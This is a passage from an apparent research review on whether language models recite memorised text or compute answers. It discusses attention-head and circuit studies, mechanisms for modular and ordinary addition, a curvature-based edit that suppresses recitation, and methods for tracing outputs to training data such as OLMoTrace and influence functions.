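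The improvement in perplexity is also less impressive than it looks. The switches were trained on WikiText-103, and the final test used different articles from the same dataset, so the remaining heads suit the kind of text they were tested on. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report each reduced model's performance only on the benchmark that guided the removal, so GPT-2-XL without 729 heads may have lost abilities that aren't needed to predict Wikipedia text.

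They also looked for a mechanism by measuring how often heads gave more than 95% of their attention to a single position. In the full GPT-2-XL, this happened 1.76 times as often on memorised text as on other text. After the removal, the ratio was 1.32. The model also became less confident. On memorised text, the average gap between the scores of its two most probable tokens fell from 7.68 to 3.86. A gap of 7.68 makes the first token about 2,200 times as probable as the second, and a gap of 3.86 makes it about 47 times as probable. On other text, the gap fell only from 2.02 to 1.76.

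Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call this evidence correlational. Concentrated attention and high confidence might occur with any very predictable text, memorised or not. Testing this would require comparing the memorised passages with equally predictable ones that the model had not memorised, which they leave to future work.

### Starting a recitation and continuing it

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the connections a model uses when it recites memorised text. They treated GPT-Neo 125M as a network of about 32,500 connections, each carrying the output of one component to another. A circuit is a small set of these connections that accounts for most of a particular behaviour.

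They started with 4,047 Wikipedia excerpts that the model recited perfectly, and shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the memorised text. They made two comparisons at the point where the model was about to either continue the memorised text or depart from it.

- *Starting a recitation.* After a shortened prompt about a South Korean fencer, the model's next word was "who", whereas the memorised text had a full stop. A similar sentence about a sprinter, which the model had not memorised, did lead it to predict a full stop. The researchers copied signals from the second sentence into the first and looked for the connections that made the model switch to the full stop.
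- *Continuing a recitation.* Here the prompt included one more memorised word. After "a Pakistani field", the model correctly continued with "hockey". They copied in signals from the same prompt with the word the model itself had preferred, "politician", and looked for the connections that made it lose "hockey".

The circuit for starting had 141 connections, and the one for continuing had only 14, or 0.04% of the total. Randomly chosen connections had almost no effect.

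The larger circuit also worked in the second comparison. Replacing the signals on its 141 connections reduced how often the model chose the memorised token from 97% to 13%, as much as replacing every signal in the model did. The 14-connection circuit did not transfer well. In the first comparison, it produced only 41% of the full effect, by lowering the competing token's score rather than raising the memorised token's.

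Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small "trigger" circuit starts recitation, while the memorised text is spread throughout the model. This would explain why recitation is easy to disrupt but the text is hard to remove. Inducing recitation was also harder than preventing it. On web pages from Common Crawl, using the larger circuit to prevent recitation reduced the share of memorised tokens from 90.5% to 5.2%, but using it to induce recitation raised the share only from 5.2% to 47.4%.

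The examples may have a simpler explanation. In the first comparison, the copied signals come from a sentence the model had not memorised, so they may carry only an ordinary preference for a full stop. In the second, the two prompts differ only in their last word. English text continues differently after "field" than after "politician", whether or not it is memorised, so the 14 connections may do little more than pass on the last word.

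Lasy and colleagues were sceptical of such a small circuit, and both circuits performed poorly when the researchers replaced the signals with zeros or averages. The study also doesn't isolate attention, because a circuit can include feed-forward layers as well as attention heads.

### Guessed and recalled text

Text that a model reproduces exactly is not all memorised in the same way, which complicates all these experiments. A model can continue a numbered list it has never stored, but it can't produce the keeper's name in the Corran Head passage without having stored it. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tested whether attention differs between such cases.

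The experiment used training passages of 64 tokens and three Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. For each passage, the attention shares in every layer were recorded as a 64-by-64 grid. Convolutional neural networks, a design common in image recognition, were then trained to identify the type of passage from these grids.

Their starting point was a taxonomy that Prashanth and colleagues had proposed in 2024. It divides memorised passages into those with more than five copies in the training data, those that follow a pattern, and the rest. Non-memorised text is a fourth class. The classifiers often confused these classes, particularly the last type of memorised passage. A simpler division into three worked better:

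- *Guessed:* the model reproduces the passage exactly, but the prompt largely determines the continuation, for instance because it repeats or follows a template.
- *Recalled:* the model reproduces the passage exactly, and the prompt does not largely determine it.
- *Non-memorised:* the model does not reproduce the passage.

Dentan and colleagues scored each taxonomy by its worst class, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the classifier's labels for a class that are right with the share of the class that it finds. The new taxonomy scored 89.0 and the earlier one 64.7. Part of the difference arises because the new taxonomy has three classes to tell apart and the earlier one has four. Rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect classification, the scores are about 84 and 53. Keeping the earlier definition of a pattern and merging the other two types of memorised passage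 gives an F1 score of 87.7 before rescaling, so the new definition of guessing adds little.

Dentan and colleagues then traced which parts of the grids helped the classifiers recognise each class. For guessed text, the most helpful parts were mostly in the lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 of 36 in the largest model. They formed diagonal lines, which appear when one stretch of text repeats another and each token attends to its earlier counterpart. For recalled text, the peak was in the last layer, where tokens attended to the few tokens immediately before them. The middle layers mattered more for non-memorised text than for recalled text.

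Dentan and colleagues infer that the final layers use these nearby tokens to fill in the gaps between the stored parts of a passage. This fits Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that many recited tokens don't depend on the prompt.

But the classifiers only detect differences in attention. Guessed passages often repeat themselves by definition, so diagonal lines would appear in their grids even if the model had never trained on those passages. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is indirect, since they did not intervene on the models and ignored the feed-forward layers.

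### Storing or routing

The main problem for the claim that attention looks up memorised text is that disabling attention also cuts the model off from most of its prompt. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Without it, a model about to name the keeper of the light could use only the last word of the prompt.

Restricting each position to attending only to itself does not show whether attention stores a name or only routes the information needed to recall it. In one imaginary model, an attention head attends from "keeper" to "Corran", and its value and output weights turn "Corran" into "Elspeth", so the name is stored in attention. In another, the head passes on "Corran" unchanged and a feed-forward layer turns it into "Elspeth", so attention only routes. The restriction stops "Corran" from reaching "keeper" in both models, so neither produces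 "Elspeth", although they store the name in different places.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a review of research on memory in brains and language models, makes the more general point that a component with a strong causal effect may be one step in a distributed process and need not be where a fact is stored.

Other tests can separate the two possibilities, at least in principle.

| Test | Expected if attention stores the passage | Expected if attention only routes |
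|---|---|---|
| Disable attention during recitation | Recitation stops | Recitation stops |
| Freeze attention while the model learns the passage | The model learns little of it | The model still learns most of it |
| Keep the attention shares, but use value and output weights from a model that never saw the passage | Recitation stops | Recitation continues |
| Disable the same heads and have the model copy a new text from its prompt | Copying can survive | Copying probably suffers too |

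Huang and colleagues ran the second test in their experiments with newly added passages. A model with frozen attention heads could still memorise text word for word, so the memorised text must have been stored in other weights. But the heads had already learned from ordinary text where to attend, so the result doesn't show that a model could memorise without attention.

Similarly, in the small models that Dong and colleagues trained from scratch, the feed-forward layers did most of the memorising, though trained attention also contributed.

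No one seems to have run the third test in exactly this form, but Huang and colleagues came close by transferring vectors from a model that had memorised the passages into one that had not. A few early components seemed to hold information specific to the passages, and these included both attention and feed-forward components, so attention may store some of a passage. It certainly stores some short facts, since some heads' weights link a subject directly to its answer.

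Neither Menta and colleagues nor Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro reported the copying test, but some of Menta and colleagues' results give a hint of what it might show. Their intervention harmed performance more on two language tasks, which depend on following a passage closely, than on two sets of questions about science and everyday physics. We would expect this if the models had partly lost access to their prompts.

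Disrupting the feed-forward layers would also provide a useful comparison. If that stops recitation too, then stopping it by disabling attention can't show that attention stores the text. The next section describes how an edit to feed-forward weights can suppress recitation.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) show how separate storing and routing can be. At many points in the training of Pythia models, they simulated an update on a passage and measured how strongly the update pushed each part of the model towards reproducing that passage. For memorised passages, the push was strongest in the feed-forward layers.

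They then set the most influential weights to zero, except for the token vectors, because changing those damaged the whole model. In Pythia-1B, removing a tiny fraction of the weights stopped recitation and hardly changed predictions for other text. Most of these weights were in attention layers. In models with up to a billion parameters, changing a single attention head was enough to stop recitation.

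A natural explanation is that the feed-forward layers learn much of the text, while recall of many different passages relies on the same head to supply a cue. Eichin and colleagues describe this first-layer head as part of a shared mechanism for memorisation. But they tested only 64 memorised sequences per model, and they caution that it is unclear how the interventions affect other predictions.

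### Early layers and late layers

Stoehr and colleagues found signs of memorisation in early layers, and Menta and colleagues found them in late ones. Dentan and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of text studied. They found that 54% of Stoehr and colleagues' samples were program code, which is easy to continue because its syntax is strict. In their view, the early layers matter mainly when the model guesses text, and the late layers when it recalls text.

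This can't be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues left out code and repetitive sequences and still found that the lower layers were the most involved in memorisation. Their filter may have missed some text that Dentan and colleagues would count as guessed, but it should have removed the most obvious cases.

The methods also differ. Gradients and simulated updates show where changing the weights would affect a passage most, while Menta and colleagues' intervention shows which attention layers a model can do without. Intervening on the early layers stopped recitation and everything else, so it can't show whether those layers have a special role in recall. Their results therefore don't contradict the findings about early layers.

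Both sets of findings would fit a process in which early heads pick up the rare words that identify a passage, later components supply the stored parts, and the last attention layers use the neighbouring words to determine the exact wording. But this account combines results from different models and methods, and nobody has tested it as a whole. One could start by repeating Menta and colleagues' intervention separately on guessed and recalled passages, as Dentan and colleagues propose. The early layers would need a milder intervention, such as disabling one head at a time.

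These models are small and old by current standards. GPT-2-XL dates from 2019, GPT-Neo from 2021 and Pythia from 2023. The largest has 12 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as the Llama model that reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. None had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

Model size also seems to matter. Disabling a late attention layer had less effect in larger models, and Eichin and colleagues could stop recitation by changing a single head, but only in the smaller ones. Larger models may have more ways to produce the same text, in which case these experiments would underestimate how hard it is to stop them from reciting.

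Running such a test on a particular output requires altering the model while it runs. Outsiders can do this with models whose weights are public, but not with a commercial chatbot. They can establish that the chatbot recited a passage, but not whether attention stored the passage or only helped to recall it.

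## Testing whether the model computed the answer

Two kinds of evidence can together show that a model computed an answer instead of guessing it. The first is correct answers on inputs shown to be absent from training. The second is a mechanism in the weights that would produce such answers, confirmed by an intervention that changes the output in the way expected if the model uses that mechanism.

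Correct answers are weak evidence that a model computed them when the questions are common in its training data. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. The web contains so many sums of this size that the models could have memorised a large share of them. Finding a pattern inside a model that looks like an algorithm is also weak evidence by itself, because the model can contain the pattern without using it to produce its answers.

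### Adding numbers on a circle

Researchers can get both kinds of evidence from small models because they choose the training data. In the best-known case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). In this arithmetic, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7.

The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and, after about 10,000 passes through that data, got nearly all the others right. Most of those answers could not have come from a stored sum, because even a model that treated 20 + 100 as the same problem as 100 + 20 would have had stored answers for only about 30% of the remaining sums.

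The weights contain a procedure with three steps.

1. The token vectors place each number a on several circles, at the angle wa, and record the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Each circle has its own w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency.
2. Attention and the feed-forward layer combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
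3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) and add up the results from all the circles:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here α_k is the strength of each frequency. If c is right, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1, its maximum. A wrong answer can also give a cosine close to 1 at a single frequency. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gives an angle of 112/113 of a turn, whose cosine is 0.998. But the same error gives different angles at the other frequencies. The model used five frequencies, and their cosines for four sizes of error are as follows.

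| Error in c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

If all five frequencies are equally strong, no wrong answer scores more than 2.59. (For an error of 16 at frequency 52, the paper gives −0.56, but the formula gives −0.65.)

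The second step requires products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and attention supplies some of them. At the "=" sign, where the model answers, each head divides almost all its attention between the two numbers. Leaving out a similar sine term, the share for a is roughly 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), and b gets the rest. If the values are cos(wa) and cos(wb), the head's output is

$$\tfrac12\big(\cos wa+\cos wb\big)+\alpha\big(\cos wa-\cos wb\big)^2$$

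Multiplying out the square gives the product. Two of the model's four heads do approximately this, and the other two mainly amplify the cosines and sines from the token vectors. Each head's scores effectively come from a lookup table, but the table has one entry per number and contains no sums.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the procedure by editing the model's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the model's loss by 70%.

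This model memorised the training pairs before it learned to compute answers. In the first 1,400 passes, it learned those pairs without using the five frequencies. The circuit then formed gradually, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. That performance improved sharply only from about pass 9,400, as weight decay cleared away the memorised answers. The model got the training pairs right throughout, so its answers to them could not have revealed the change from memorising to computing. Removing the five frequencies did reveal it, because this hardly affected performance on the training pairs at first but harmed it later.

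Researchers' tools can affect whether they find such a mechanism. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication found no structure as simple, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simple one by using discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network adds these exponents, much as the other network adds numbers.

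A mechanism found in one model may not explain how another model works. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks learned different circuits for modular addition when researchers changed the training settings.

### Applying a rule from the prompt

A transformer can also apply a rule it first encounters in the prompt. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) trained a small model on puzzles with invented symbols. A prompt might state that A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and that "B S D" means "pink blue pink". The model then has to translate "A S B". The example shows that S gives the last symbol's colour, then the first's, then the last's again, so the answer is "blue red blue".

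After training on 10,000 puzzles, the model solved 94% of 2,000 new ones. Individual definitions in the test puzzles could also appear in the training puzzles, but no test puzzle had the same full combination of definitions as a training puzzle.

Tang and colleagues traced the solution through the attention heads. Some heads record that "pink" in the example came from the third position and "blue" from the first. Others find which symbols now occupy those positions, here B and A. Another head goes through the example's output in order, and a final head picks the colour that matches each position. In this account, every step is an attention lookup within the prompt, but together the steps produce an answer that the prompt does not contain.

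To test the account, the researchers swapped the position information for A and B inside one head. The final head's attention moved from red to blue, as they had predicted. Random shuffling did not produce this shift. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76% after the swap, but many answers stayed correct because other heads do similar work.

The model computes its answers, but only in the format it was trained on. When the researchers moved the function symbol to the front, writing "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance.

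### New text from a memorised source

A model can give good answers to new text and still rely on memorised statistics. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) showed this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities for moving between them.

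Such a table contains the same information as bigram counts, which record how often one token follows another. The experiment therefore also tests how well n-gram counts (counts of short runs of tokens) predict a model's choices. Gibson and colleagues compared the models' predictions with several formulas. Some used only the counts in the prompt, while others used those counts to identify which training chain had produced the sequence and then predicted from that chain's table.

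The number of training chains determined which formula fitted best.

- *Below about 94 chains,* the models identified the chain and used its memorised table. They did not generalise to new chains.
- *Between about 94 and 7,000,* they first learned to count pairs in the prompt, which works for any chain, but switched to memorised tables with enough further training.
- *Above about 7,000,* they kept counting pairs in the prompt. The threshold is an extrapolation, and another estimate in the same paper puts it at about 5,000.

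With few chains, bigram statistics from training predicted the model's choices very well, even for sequences it had never seen. Both the test question and the rule behind it therefore have to be new, or the model may only be recognising a familiar source.

The general method used induction heads, but in the memorising models the second attention layer averaged information from the whole sequence into one vector that identified the chain. The last feed-forward layer produced the prediction from this vector and the current state. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector with one from another chain, the model predicted from the other chain's table. This is a clear case of learned association, in which attention gathers the cue and a feed-forward layer supplies what the model memorised.

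Near the lower threshold, the method the model ended up using depended partly on which one it learned faster. When the researchers slowed the learning of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorisation easier by giving the model the identity of the chain in its input, the threshold rose about tenfold. At 94 chains, some training runs soon learned the general method and others never did, although the runs differed only in their random starting weights.

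Agreement with n-gram counts is harder to interpret when the text is ordinary language. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" matches the counts whether it learned the whole phrase or retrieved the fact in the three steps that Geva and colleagues traced. A long, unusual prompt probably never occurred in full in the training data, and counts for shorter sequences leave out most of the prompt.

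### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text. Researchers disagree about how the models do arithmetic, but they agree that a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position and that the middle and late feed-forward layers work out the answer.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that these layers use a "bag of heuristics". They studied two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, the main parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. In the middle and late feed-forward layers, only about 200 neurons per layer were important. In Geva and colleagues' description of these layers, each neuron is one key with its value.

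Each neuron responds to a simple pattern. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all numbers in that range more probable. Others might do the same for numbers from 120 to 165, or for numbers ending in 8. In this simplified example, only 158 fits all three patterns, although no neuron stores the answer to 226 − 68. The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern.

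They then tested the idea by switching off neurons. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems that matched the pattern by 29 points on average, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, whereas switching off randomly chosen important neurons reduced it much less. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but together the neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

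Kantamneni and Tegmark found more structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their account, a number's vector combines a component that grows with the number and positions on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this representation a helix because it combines a line with circles. The model adds two numbers by rotating around the circles, as in modular addition.

On the circle of period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. For the sum 36 + 59, the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5, the last digit of 95. On the circle of period 100, the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95 itself.

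Interventions support the idea that GPT-J represents numbers as a helix. While the model worked on a sum, the researchers replaced the vector for the first number with the helix's approximation of a different number's vector. This raised the score of the answer to the sum with the new number by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used that number's real vector. A polynomial with as many terms raised the score by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect.

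In GPT-J, a group of attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, carries the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and later ones turn it into a token. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the model performs the addition itself, in which it combines the two helices into a third.

The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle of period 2, and one that responds to a range could be reading a slower circle or the line. The studies reach different conclusions about whether a single procedure organises these neurons. GPT-J gets about one in five two-digit sums wrong, which suggests that any such procedure is at best imprecise. Nikankin and colleagues could have missed structure because they defined the patterns themselves, as they acknowledge.

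The model may have memorised the rules that its neurons apply, but it gets the answer by combining them. Neither account supports the idea that it looks up a stored sum. Combining rules counts as computation in this report if it also works for sums that were absent from training. Both studies used numbers that fit in one token, so models that read numbers digit by digit may work differently.

In the addition example described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku also combined the sum's approximate size with its exact last digit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that produced this evidence. The method replaces the feed-forward layers with an approximation made of more interpretable parts, but it takes the attention shares as given. It can therefore trace what information attention moved, but not why.

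Ameisen and colleagues also asked a smaller model to complete the acronym for the National Digital Analytics Group. The prompt ended with "N", and the model added "DAG". For each of the three added letters, they traced a separate path through the model from the word to its initial. The organisation does not exist, so this looks like a general procedure for making acronyms.

Lindsey and colleagues found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Its representation of "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before it began the second line. When the researchers replaced this plan with "green" at the line break, the probability of the last word changed, but making the same change at other positions had no effect. They found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined.

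### Removing weights that few inputs use

Researchers can edit a model's weights so that it can no longer recite memorised training data, then test whether it still reasons. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) developed such an edit in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. It uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction.

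For a single memorised passage, some directions are steep, because a small change ruins the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions, so these directions are nearly flat on average over a large body of text. Directions that many inputs use remain steep. The edit therefore removes the flat directions:

1. The researchers run about 20 million tokens through the model. For each feed-forward matrix W, they record the vectors that enter it and the gradients at its output.
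2. They find the main directions in the gradients, u_i, and in the input vectors, v_j, and how strong each direction is. They call these strengths λ_i and μ_j.
3. They rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions:

$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j,\qquad \text{estimated curvature}=\lambda_i\mu_j$$

4. They keep the components with the highest curvature until these account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

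For example, if the strengths are 4 and 1 on one side and 3 and 1 on the other, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The total is 20, so the edit keeps only the first component.

The researchers edited two of the three matrices in each of feed-forward layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo 2 7B. They compared the result with Balanced Subnet, an earlier method that needs a list of memorised passages to suppress. The historical quotations were not on that list.

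| | Unedited model | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations completed exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |

The edit stopped most recitation without needing a list of passages to target, although the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text. Curvature may not be essential for stopping recitation, since the model recited just 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations after an edit based only on the matrix's own main directions.

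Merullo and colleagues then tested what else the curvature edit had damaged.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

The edit impaired the model's recitation without similarly impairing its logical reasoning, which suggests that the model does not reason by reciting stored passages. One of the reasoning tests used an invented language whose rules appear only in the prompt. On another test, which used true-or-false expressions, the edited model correctly answered one that the original model got wrong.

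The edit harmed recitation most, followed by arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On a harder mathematics test, its score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

The damage from the edit might mean that the model had memorised many sums, or that exact calculation needs weights that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which explanation is right. Flat directions might contain either a precise mechanism like the helix or a collection of memorised rules, so the damage does not prove that the model had memorised an answer.

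Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities. Many training documents mention a country's largest city, so the model may recall it using weights that many inputs share.

An experiment with image classifiers provides a cleaner control. The researchers gave 10% of the training images random labels, which no rule could predict, so they knew exactly what the model had to memorise. Before the edit, the model gave the random label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The model could recognise most of the randomly labelled images, but the memorised labels had overridden its classification.

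The language-model edit left every attention head unchanged and still stopped most recitation, which provides the comparison missing from the tests of attention. But it does not show where all the text is stored either. Slightly different prompts raised the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories completely.

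### Proofs of open problems

Merullo and colleagues point out that models have succeeded at new tasks near the limits of human ability, which they see as strong evidence that memorisation cannot explain everything models do. An open mathematical problem would be an especially clear test. It has no published solution, so a model that solves it cannot have copied a finished answer.

But we can't tell from a valid proof how the model arrived at it. Every technique in the proof could come from the training data, even if the combination is new. A model can also write down intermediate results and read them back through attention, so it does not have to work out the whole proof in one pass through the network.

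A model that solves a problem by recombining known techniques is still computing, by the standard used here, if the solution was absent from its training data. How much a proof draws on particular papers is a separate question. Influence studies of reasoning have begun to address it for simpler problems.

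## Tracing an output to training examples

A model depends on its training data whether it recites a passage or works out an answer. Researchers use three methods to find out which data an output depends on. The fastest is to search the training data for the output's own words, which takes seconds. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to the output, and scoring a whole training set this way takes about as much computing as training the model did. Counterfactual retraining trains the model again without certain examples, which requires a new training run for each set of examples tested.

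All three methods require the training data, which developers often keep private. Influence functions also require the model's weights, and retraining requires the means to train the model.

### Searching for the output's words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning all of that for each query would be impractical, so the researchers built an index in advance. It lists every position in the data, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. To look up a stretch of output, the software finds the place where it would fall in this list. If the data don't contain the whole stretch, one of the two entries next to that place has the longest partial match.

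Suppose an output contains "the parish paid a schoolteacher", and its neighbours in the list are "the parish paid a schoolmaster" and "the parish paid a sexton". No other text in the data shares a longer opening with it than these two do, so the longest match in whole words is "the parish paid a". The software needs only one lookup for each starting point in the output, and it runs them in parallel. The full procedure has five steps.

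1. Find the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, which are usually long or contain rare words. For an output of 458 tokens, the tool keeps 23 stretches.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
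5. Rank the documents by BM25, a standard keyword score that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight.

In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

A match shows that the words were in the training data and that the model could have learned them there, but not that it did. Common phrases turn up in documents that had nothing to do with the output, and if a stretch of text occurs in more than ten documents, the tool picks ten at random. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the output.

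In one example from the OLMoTrace paper, OLMo correctly solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Its working included a line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace found that line word for word in the training data. The model may have remembered the line, but it would also have written the same line if it had applied the formula afresh, because there are few ways to write it.

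A lack of matches is hard to interpret too. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, traced 26,382 English answers to moral dilemmas with OLMoTrace. Word-for-word matches covered only about 3.1% of the tokens, and the share was almost the same for right and wrong answers. They conclude that the model had abstracted from its training data instead of reproducing it. But the figure probably leaves out many shorter or more ordinary matches, since OLMoTrace keeps only the most distinctive ones. A model that paraphrased a single source would also produce few word-for-word matches.

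An exact search can fail to find the source of a code fragment if some of its names have been changed. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, cut fragments from 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and tried to find the originals. They scored each method by how high it ranked the true source, where 100 means always first and 50 means always second. On 60-token fragments, OLMoTrace, which uses exact search, scored 44.3, because each changed name splits a match into shorter pieces that occur in many files.

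The paper's own method scored 89.6. It first looks for code with a similar vector, then counts the short character sequences that the fragment and each candidate share, so one changed name has little effect on the match. The comparison somewhat favours this method, since only about half of the fragments in its test seem to have been altered. On 7-token fragments, which rarely contain a changed name, OLMoTrace scored higher, at 26.1 against 10.5.

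Gurioli and colleagues deliberately excluded code that does the same job in a different form. Such code might be reworked from one source or generalised from many, so a search has no single right answer to find. The same is true of paraphrased prose, so tracing either one requires a method that doesn't rely on wording.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much the probability of an output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s. The score of a training example x is

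$$I(x)=-\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, f for the logarithm of the output's probability, and L(x, θ) for the model's loss on x. ∇ denotes a gradient, which lists the effect of raising each weight slightly. The factors are easiest to follow from right to left.

- −∇L(x, θ) is the push that the example gives the weights during training, towards making its own text more probable.
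- H⁻¹ turns the push into a movement of the weights. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. In a sharply curved direction, the other examples hold the weights in place, so the push has little effect. In a nearly flat direction, the same push moves them a long way.
- ∇f(θ) turns this movement into a change in the output's log-probability.

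For example, suppose a model has two weights and a training example pushes on each with strength 1. If the curvatures are 10 and 0.5, the weights move by 0.1 and 2. If the output's log-probability rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 0.2 for each unit of the second, the score is 0.1 × 3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7. Without H, the score would be 1 × 3 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.2, and nearly all of it would come from the first weight, which moves by only 0.1.

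A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The best-known approximations, K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC, treat each layer separately and build its part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. The scores are still slow to compute. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 1,161 seconds for 1,000 training examples. At that rate, OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take about 118 years on the same hardware.

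*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula also rests on assumptions that don't hold for large models. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards there in every direction. But developers usually stop training earlier, and in some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, so H has no usable inverse. The standard fixes make the calculation possible, but the result no longer estimates the effect of leaving an example out.

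The formula also handles groups of examples poorly. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, but removing both makes the model lose the fact. Finally, random variation makes each retrained model slightly different, so the quantity the formula estimates varies somewhat.

### Facts and reasoning

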